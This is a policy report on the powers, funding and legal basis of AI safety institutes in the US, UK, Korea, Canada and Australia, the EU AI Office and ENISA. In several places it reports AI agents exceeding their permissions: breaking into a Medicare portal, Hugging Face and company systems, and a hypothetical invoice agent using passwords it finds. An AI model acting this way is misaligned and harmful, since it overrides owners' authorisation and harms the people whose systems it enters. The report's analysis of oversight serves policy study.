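The centre also stopped publishing reports on how individual models performed. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. In late November, the newest assessment on the centre's website was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre did publish its incident practices in October.

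The earlier reports included assessments of Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outside researchers can download those models and check the results. They cannot do this with an unreleased American model, so the public loses more when the centre does not publish its findings on one. NDTV adds that the centre had revealed little about its methods even while it was publishing.

The halt is hard to reconcile with the budget request the administration sent to Congress in April. NIST aimed to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 if the centre received the extra money, and four if it did not. It planned to reach 12 a year by 2029.

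### Moving closer to the White House

The White House was involved well before the reports of autumn 2026. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage the centre with him, according to Reuters, which cites The Information. Under the plan reported in October, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

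The account of staff answering informally to a White House office comes from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current employees. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics told ABC News that the administration might politicise decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. An informal arrangement adds to the problem because outsiders have no written rule to consult on who may see a finding, change it or block its publication.

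Others argue that closeness to the President would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence where it was, and an independent tester may achieve very little if nobody consults it. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that CAISI was missing from it even though the Commerce Department took part.

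So far there is more evidence for influence than for money, because the centre's allocation had not risen by November. There is also some evidence for the critics' view, since Cairncross's office made the September request to withhold new models from the UK institute. Officials who report to him may struggle to separate technical judgements about models from the administration's aims for American companies. The halt in model reports is weaker evidence, because no one has shown that the White House ordered it.

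On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the War Department's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

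Trump said the force's job was coordination, which includes dealing with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. He announced no new power to test models or compel developers. None of the four named leaders is from the Commerce Department, and Kratsios and Cairncross are not among them. CAISSI is therefore formally under NIST, takes informal direction from the White House and works in a field that a separate group coordinates.

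### Standards for AI agents

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative deals with agents more directly than the centre's list of tasks does. NIST wants people to be able to adopt agents with confidence, agents to act securely for their users, and different systems to work together.

A technical standard could help with the invoice agent by specifying how an agent identifies itself to another company's server and proves what its owner has allowed it to do. The supplier's server could then require proof that the manufacturer had authorised the login, so a password from an old email would not be enough. This would work only if both companies used the standard.

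NIST's AI announcements up to mid-November include no finished standard from the initiative. The most relevant recent output is CAISSI's incident practices, which are voluntary, like NIST's standards, and do not set technical rules for the agents themselves.

CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. If the government later made a voluntary standard for AI agents a condition of its contracts, companies that wanted its business would have to comply, though others could still ignore the standard.

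### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress disagree on whether to give the existing centre a firmer legal basis and more money, or to make testing compulsory.

| Proposal | Testing of models | Money for the centre | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Voluntary | $20 million a year authorized, fiscal 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
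| Amendment to that bill | Voluntary | $100 million a year authorized | Sponsor withdrew it on 25 June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory review by the NSA | None reported | Introduced on 10 November 2026 and referred to two House committees |

The House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write the centre into law as part of NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the committee approved it unanimously. The bill would prevent a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre at will, but this protection would expire after five years.

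The centre could conduct both classified and unclassified evaluations, and the bill adds radiological and nuclear threats to the risks it would examine. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the centre some of the influence that supporters of the move to the White House want, without moving its staff.

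Under the bill, testing would stay voluntary, and the director would gain no regulatory or enforcement power. The director could not publish information developers share without their consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the related activity. Developers would therefore have less to fear from being candid, an advantage the UK institute also has, but a regulator could not act on the evidence they supplied even if it revealed a serious danger. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so the current lack of published results could continue.

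The $20 million authorization is less than the $27 million the President requested for 2027. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to authorize $100 million a year, according to Roll Call. He withdrew it after admitting that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, whatever amount it authorized.

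The bill would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the Vice President earns. Obernolte also proposed removing this cap, then withdrew that amendment too. Because the centre competes with AI companies for staff, flexible pay could matter almost as much as a larger budget.

Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would write the centre into law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Their FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) seems to have developed from that draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and it would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems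 that help build new models.

The American AI Security Act goes furthest on testing. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that the review would take place before a model's first release and again after any substantial modification.

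The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. The government could therefore hold back a model it considered dangerous, a power that both CAISSI and the UK institute lack.

However, the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The value of the power would therefore depend on the NSA having enough qualified staff to finish each review on time, and an underfunded agency would let models through by default. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack its capacity and security clearances.

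The reviews would cover capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It is unclear whether they would cover an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions when none of these capabilities is involved. An intelligence agency might publish even less than CAISI does.

These bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Gottheimer and Trahan will be in the majority in the new House and Obernolte's party will be in the minority. Gottheimer has said he thinks the next Congress could legislate on subjects including accountability for rogue AI agents.

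## What powers do other national AI safety institutes have?

The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India, Australia and France began without the legal power to make developers hand over models. South Korea has since given its institute a legal basis. Australia plans to require independent evaluation, although a separate regulator would punish companies that refuse.

| Country | How the institute began | Host body | Basis in law |
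|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Government launch, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None at founding |
| Singapore | Government gave the role to an existing research centre, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | None at founding |
| Canada | Government launch, November 2024 | Federal industry department | None at founding |
| South Korea | Government launch, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
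| India | Minister's announcement, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, working through universities and other partners | None at founding |
| France | Government decision, January 2025 | Several existing public bodies, which the government coordinates | None at founding |
| Australia | Ministers' announcement, November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None; government plans legislation for 2027 |

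All seven governments set up their institutes within existing organisations. This is quick because the host already has offices, a payroll and often some of the engineers. But such an institute can compel a developer only if its host already has that power or a legislature later grants it.

### South Korea puts its institute into law

South Korea opened its institute as an affiliate of ETRI, a state-funded research body. On the same day, 24 companies and institutions formed a consortium around it. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute was "not a regulatory agency" and promised that safety rules would not become obstacles for companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper also reported a shortage of staff for international work.

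A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which gives the institute a legal basis, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period, according to APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* says the institute's role is to oversee assessments of safety and trust. The Act also imposes safety duties on developers of frontier AI. Korean officials called these duties a world first, although the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025.

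The Korean institute's basis in law gives it some protection that its British and American counterparts lack, but does not give it the power to inspect companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), and can investigate suspected breaches and order companies to correct them.

If a developer declines to share an unreleased model with the institute, the institute can test the public version and report the refusal to the ministry. The ministry would then need grounds under the Act to intervene, and a developer's refusal to share a model voluntarily may not be enough. The grace period runs until January 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly the ministry will use its powers.

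### Canada commits money for five years

Canada's institute has $50 million over five years, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. The sum is presumably in Canadian dollars and comes to $10 million a year if spread evenly. Five-year funding helps the institute recruit engineers, because it can offer them contracts for several years, and lets it start research that will take more than a year to produce results. The US government's testing centre depends on annual appropriations, so its funding is less certain.

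The institute is part of a government department and has funding but no regulatory power over developers. The federal bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, so the institute had no dedicated AI regulator to which it could refer a developer that refused to cooperate.

If a developer refuses a Canadian tester's request, the tester can use only open models and the public versions of closed ones, as in Britain. The tester can also pay university researchers to study these models.

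### Australia starts small

In 2024 the Australian government announced an AI advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails, but in November 2025 it replaced the body with a safety institute. The institute's job, according to Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, is to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks.

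*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a briefing to ministers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that the institute "has no statutory powers", is not an enforcement body and will not advise the public. The institute is a branch of the department with four teams. One looks for emerging risks, one tests advanced systems, one advises agencies and regulators, and one tracks how those regulators respond to the risks they hear about. The briefing does not give staff numbers.

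The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* shows that the government allocated the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Only A$3.5 million was for the first year, according to Dudley-Nicholson, so the other three years average about A$8.8 million. The permanent funding is about a tenth lower than that average. She puts the British institute's budget at A$120 million a year, roughly fourteen times the Australian institute's average for those three years.

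When Senator David Pocock raised this gap at a parliamentary hearing, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would grow stronger over time. He compared its structure with that of the British and Canadian institutes, which also began inside government departments. Pocock had the better case on funding. An institute of this size can run some of its own tests, but it will have to choose which models to test and rely on partners for the rest.

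Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, and with CSIRO, the national science agency. The institute also has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes to share testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks, according to Charlton in *AI Safety Forum*. He did not mention sharing the models themselves.

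The institute's work explicitly includes AI agents. With the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, it is studying what happens when many companies' agents deal with one another. Charlton compares the problem to city traffic, where every driver can follow the rules and still end up in a jam. In the invoice agent example, the supplier might have its own agent guarding the server, and the two agents could agree to a file exchange that neither company would have approved. Testing either agent alone could miss this. The research also covers how a malicious instruction spreads from one agent to others.

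### A regulator for Australia

After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal, the Australian government decided voluntary cooperation was no longer enough. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. The government is still writing the legislation and plans to introduce it in 2027 (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

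The law would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
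- adapt as standards change

The third duty would change the institute's position most. At present, a developer can ignore the institute's request without legal penalty. Under the proposal, the regulator could penalize a company that did not allow independent checks of its models, so the institute would not need powers of its own. The British committee has recommended a similar division of work, with a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute.

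Accounts of the institute's role in this differ. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports officials saying that it would carry out the independent assessments, whereas Piper Alderman says it would provide technical expertise and oversight. The difference matters for the budget, because the government settled the A$29.8 million a year before it proposed compulsory evaluation, and testing every frontier model on sale in Australia would be a much larger job than testing a selection. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people who would do the testing were "in the plan".

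The announcement also does not specify which companies and models the law would cover, how large the penalties would be, when the duties would start, or whether "independent evaluation" means access before release. If companies could withhold access until release, the Australian institute could test little more than it already can.

### What happens when a model stays in America

The differences between these institutes can matter little when a developer restricts access to a model. Anthropic limited its September 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. The restriction applied equally to the Korean institute, which has a statute, the Canadian one, which has a five-year budget, and the Australian one, which has memorandums. According to ITPro, British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

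A legal duty to allow evaluation might have changed Anthropic's decision, but only if the company valued the Australian market, which is small for an American developer, more than the restriction. Information Age reports that the Australian government is also trying to persuade AI companies to train models in the country, which it believes would give the authorities more "access and influence". Data centres and staff in Australia would be within reach of its courts and regulators, but they would not remove an American export restriction, and a company that disliked the new law could build elsewhere.

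### How the institutes share work

Governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 so that their testers could compare methods. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's mandate also shifted towards the science of testing.

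The network depends on voluntary cooperation and appears to have no budget or legal authority of its own. Members contribute their own staff and expertise to its tests. The network cannot order a developer to supply a model or a member to act on a result, so a company that refuses to cooperate with one institute faces little additional risk from the network as a whole.

Sharing work still saves effort, particularly for the smaller institutes. One member can design a test, another can translate it, and a third can check whether the scoring makes sense. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led one such exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. Australia contributed researchers from CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation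 AI models* (2025).

### The joint test of AI agents

The network's third exercise, published on 17 July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the same three countries led it, and the other participants came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea. The named participants do not include the United States or India.

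The third joint testing exercise covered three risks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyber-attacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants tested a mix of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks.

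The participants were mainly interested in how to test agents, and much less in which model did best. Singapore's AI safety institute describes the aim as building common best practices for testing agents. The participants' main conclusion was that testing agents is still a developing science. The results are not a ranking or a certificate that a particular agent is safe.

Method comes first because institutes that test an identical agent in different ways can report very different results. Suppose institutes in Singapore and France both test whether the invoice agent leaks a supplier's bank details. Singapore gives its instructions in English, lets the agent take 50 steps, and counts a leak only if the details reach an outsider. France gives its instructions in French, stops the agent after 20 steps, and counts any message that includes the details unnecessarily. A developer could then quote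 whichever leak rate was lower.

A chatbot test involves fewer such choices because the tester mostly has to judge one answer. An agent can take a harmful step and still give a final answer that looks harmless, so the tester has to read the record of what it did. These records are long, and testers often use a second AI model to grade them. That model may grade less reliably in Korean or Kiswahili than in English, in which case some of the apparent difference in safety between languages comes from grading errors.

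Public benchmarks make these problems easier to find because every institute can run the same task and compare results. But a developer may have trained its model on the published tasks, deliberately or not, and the model would then do better on them than on new ones. Keeping some tasks secret would reduce this risk, but outsiders could no longer check the results themselves.

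## What can the European AI Office demand from AI developers?

The European AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test its model, require changes and impose fines. As a last resort, it can require the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The British, American and Australian institutes have no comparable powers. By early December, the Office appeared to have formally used only its mildest power, the request for information.

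The AI Act gives most of these powers to the European Commission as a whole. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules. The adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), confirms that only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, under Article 88 of the AI Act. It also strengthens the AI Office's powers over AI systems built on those models, which include most agents.

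### From a question to a fine

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", to test them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

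If the Office heard that the model inside the invoice agent often logs in with passwords it happens to find, the Office would probably start with one of its technical dialogues. The European Commission expects these dialogues to intensify now that formal powers exist, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. For example, the Commission could ask for the results of every test in which the model could have used someone else's password. The request states the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to the legal text reproduced by DATUREX (2024), the provider has to reply and remains responsible for the information its lawyers send.

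Under Article 92, the Office can then evaluate the model if the information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request technical access to the model, including its source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed procedure also listed the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. With that access, an evaluator could probably run the model without the company's filters. The UK institute can do this only if the developer agrees.

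The Commission can respond to what it finds by requesting measures under Article 93. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with the provider's basic duties
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk
- restricting the model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it

In the invoice case, mitigation might mean retraining the model not to use other people's passwords. The provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This gives both sides a reason to settle.

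Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. A company that ignores the first request may face a fine without any evaluation of its model.

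Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transitional period in which to comply, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Office therefore has to check when a developer released a model before deciding which duties to enforce.

### The first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, saw the Office's approach at first hand. The later date falls on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn, according to Boursorama's *IA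 : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Boursorama reports that more than 30 companies received requests across both sets, but Mondaq applies that number to the copyright set alone. The Office probably questioned far fewer companies about safety, since few develop models advanced enough for the systemic-risk duties to apply.

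The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing. Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request", although it can be fined for a misleading answer. But Article 91, which covers models, requires the provider to answer. Mondaq also describes the requests as legally binding, so a model developer would be unwise to treat them as optional because of their title.

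OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and then used its formal power less than a month after its powers began, following the sequence the Commission had promised.

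No evaluation under Article 92, corrective measure or fine appears to have followed by early December. The Office has tested at least one frontier model, Anthropic's Mythos, but The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that this took months because of US export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Office's strongest threat is to remove a model from the European market, which has little force when the developer or the US government already keeps it out.

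The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make it less dependent on developers' test results, though it would still need access to the models.

### What the scientific panel adds

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities. Under Article 91, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, if it gives good reasons. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out that evaluation.

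If a panel member discovers that several companies' agents are using stolen passwords, the panel can alert the Office without waiting for a complaint. But the panel cannot demand the model or impose a fine, and the Office decides whether to act.

The panel first met shortly before enforcement began, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use these rights. The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His work includes advising on how to test and evaluate models.

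### How many people, and whose money?

Three staff figures for the Office are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 125 | The whole Office | October 2026 |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Late July 2026 |
| 38 | Additional staff to monitor AI companies | Late July 2026 |

The total comes from The New Indian Express. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure for the evaluation unit, which is the closest to a count of people working on AI safety. The figure of 38 comes from AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but those staff may do other work, since the Office also enforces rules on deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Adding the three figures would probably count many people twice.

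Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, thinks the Office has nowhere near enough staff. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than four times the size of the evaluation unit, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because supervision also requires lawyers and people to read companies' documents.

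The Omnibus amended Article 64 to promise "adequate resources" for enforcement, but it sets no amount and leaves the decision to the EU's normal budget process. The introduction to the law also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage gives the Office a budget of its own, so the Commission can still move staff and funds between the Office and other priorities.

If an AI system under the Office's supervision breaks the rules, the Office can charge the company for the full cost of its enforcement work, including staff. Fines for such violations go into the general EU budget, so the Office has no financial incentive to impose them, but it also cannot use them to hire more engineers.

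The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models under Article 92. For AI systems, the Omnibus lets the Office appoint external experts and auditors, or borrow specialists from national authorities with their agreement. Some high-risk systems also need an independent check before they go on sale. If the Office supervises such a system, the Commission must assign the check to an approved testing body, which the provider pays directly. The Commission can withdraw the task if the body does it badly.

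### Is an agent a model or a system?

The Act usually treats an agent as a system built on a model. In the invoice case, the model is the part that reads a message and decides what to do next. The agent is the whole product, including the email account, the file access and the software that lets it log in to a server.

A company that sells access to a model is a model provider, and a company that adds tools to the model and sells the resulting agent is a system provider. One company can be both. The Office always supervises the model, but under Article 75(1), as amended by the Omnibus, who supervises the agent depends on who supplied it.

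| Who supplied the model and the agent | Who supervises the agent's provider | Who supervises the manufacturer using it |
|---|---|---|
| One company, or two in the same group | AI Office | National authority |
| Two unrelated companies | National authority | National authority |
| Any company, if the agent is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | National authority |

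If a company supplies both the model and the agent and also uses the agent in its own business, the Office supervises that use too. Without the extension to companies in the same group, a developer could change supervisors by moving its agent business into a subsidiary.

Even when one company supplies both the model and the system, national authorities keep responsibility for systems related to products under certain EU safety laws and for sensitive uses in critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. A developer that sells the same agent for office work and for running a power grid could therefore answer to both the AI Office and a national authority.

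A national authority can ask the Office to investigate a suspected violation by a system the Office supervises. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time for a product whose developer may change it every few weeks.

### Strong powers over agents, few rules to enforce

Under the new Article 75a, the Office can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain how it works and preserve relevant data. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, with help from national police if the company obstructs it. Under Article 75c, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. But an inspection in Dublin or Paris may reveal little if the company trains its models and keeps its records in California.

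The Office cannot yet use these powers to enforce the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it can mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain harmful practices and its transparency rules, which require some systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The invoice agent would probably violate neither by logging in to the supplier's server. The high-risk duties would not change much for the agent even once they apply, because matching invoices is not a high-risk use.

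The Office can act more effectively through the model the agent runs on. If that model is one of the most advanced, its provider has to assess and reduce the risks of cyber offence and loss of control. If the model routinely broke into servers, that would be relevant evidence, even if each break-in was minor. For a less capable model, Article 55 does not apply, and the Office can demand little from the provider beyond meeting its documentation and copyright duties.

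The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in Annex XIV, as an example of emerging technology in a list of technologies that testing bodies use when they apply for approval. This may help authorities find testers who understand agents, but the annex does not define an agent or give providers of agents any duties.

### Does the Act already cover agents that escape?

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the AI Act's rules "fully fit for purpose" and argued that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Some duties begin before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission once a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. On this view, the Act does not need a separate category for agents, because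 the provider has to control what the model does wherever it runs.

Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament disagree, arguing that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", which is when the summer's incidents happened. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives them some support because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts also question how far the Commission's powers extend. It also describes how a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

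The Commission's position is strong for an advanced model already on sale, because the exclusion no longer applies, even if the developer is still testing the model. Its position is weaker for a model that no customer has used. The duty to notify shows that the Act covers some unreleased models, but not that every safety duty applies to them. A developer fined for an escape during testing would have good reason to challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

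After release, assigning responsibility may be the harder problem. If a customer's agent hacks a website, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin. The model's provider, the agent's provider and the customer may all have contributed. The EU shelved a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to hold providers accountable for harm. The Office can fine a provider for breaking the AI Act, but the fine would not compensate the supplier whose server the invoice agent entered.

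## What is ENISA funded to do?

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments, drafts certification schemes, reports on threats and runs shared databases. It cannot inspect or fine companies. Its subsidy from the EU budget is €26.5 million in 2026. The European Commission also pays it separately for some large projects, including a reserve of private teams that help with major cyber incidents. The published 2026 budget gives no figure for these separate payments, so ENISA's funding appears to have fallen by almost half in a year.

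### Advice at EU level, enforcement at national level

Until 2019, ENISA worked under temporary mandates that lawmakers had to keep renewing. The Cybersecurity Act made its mandate permanent that year and defined the agency as a centre of expertise for member states and EU institutions. Other laws have since given it more specific tasks.

| Law | What ENISA does | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act | Drafts certification schemes, publishes threat reports, runs exercises | The Commission adopts the schemes; national authorities supervise their use |
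| NIS2 Directive | Runs the EU Vulnerability Database, supports networks of national response teams, reports every two years on the state of EU cybersecurity | National authorities inspect and fine operators in critical sectors; national teams help with incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sets up and runs a platform for reporting flaws and incidents in digital products | National market surveillance authorities check products and punish violations |
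| Cyber Solidarity Act | Manages the EU Cybersecurity Reserve and reviews major incidents | States request help; private contractors supply it |
| AI Act | Sits permanently on the forum that advises the Commission | The AI Office and national authorities enforce the rules |

If the supplier whose server the invoice agent entered were an electricity company, its national authority could inspect it under NIS2 and fine it for weak security. ENISA could help write the guidance the inspector uses, and might learn of the login later if the national authority passed on a report.

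The EU Vulnerability Database might not record the event, because it lists flaws in products and the agent used a valid password. The database's entries usually concern software that an attacker can exploit, though an agent's habit of using any password it finds could arguably count as a flaw too.

ENISA comes closest to investigating when it reviews a major incident. According to heise online's *Digital threats*, the Commission or national authorities can ask it to review a particular incident, and it must then report its findings and recommendations. A review could establish how one agent product got into servers in several countries, but any order or fine would have to come from another authority.

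Certification gives ENISA more lasting influence over products, but it is slow. The Commission asks for a scheme, ENISA drafts it with experts and national authorities, and the Commission turns the draft into law. The Commission requested the first scheme, which covers the security of technology products, in 2019 and adopted it in 2024. The first certificates followed in 2025. If a scheme for AI agents began today and took as long, its first certificates would come in 2032. Under the AI Act, a suitable certificate can count as evidence that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but ENISA is still working on schemes for cloud services, 5G networks, digital identity wallets and outsourced security services.

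ENISA publishes weekly, annual and specialised threat assessments, which combine its own monitoring with incident reports from member states. In November 2026 it rated the threat to the EU as "substantial" and gave member states an average cybersecurity score of 71.53 out of 100, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). Governments do not have to act on a low score.

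### Where the 2026 budget goes

ENISA's total budget for 2026 is €27.2 million, according to its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026). Almost all of it comes from the EU subsidy, which rose by about 2 percent. Non-EU countries that take part in the agency's work contribute another €0.7 million.

Staff cost €16.0 million, or 59 percent of the total. Buildings, equipment and IT cost €4.3 million. The remaining €6.9 million funds operations, with €1.3 million going to meetings and travel and €5.6 million to the agency's core work.

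In its work programme, ENISA (2026) divides the €5.6 million among seven activities:

- €1.9 million for IT platforms and support for the networks of national authorities
- €1.3 million for analysing threats, incidents and vulnerabilities
- €1.2 million for certification and product security, which are two separate activities
- €1.2 million for policy advice, critical sectors and training, which are three

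The Commission uses separate money to fund an eighth activity, direct help for states preparing for attacks or recovering from them.

These sums exclude salaries, so they understate the cost of each activity. For example, the €267,295 budget of the policy team that maintains the cybersecurity index doesn't cover the salaries of its roughly ten staff.

### Why the total appears to halve

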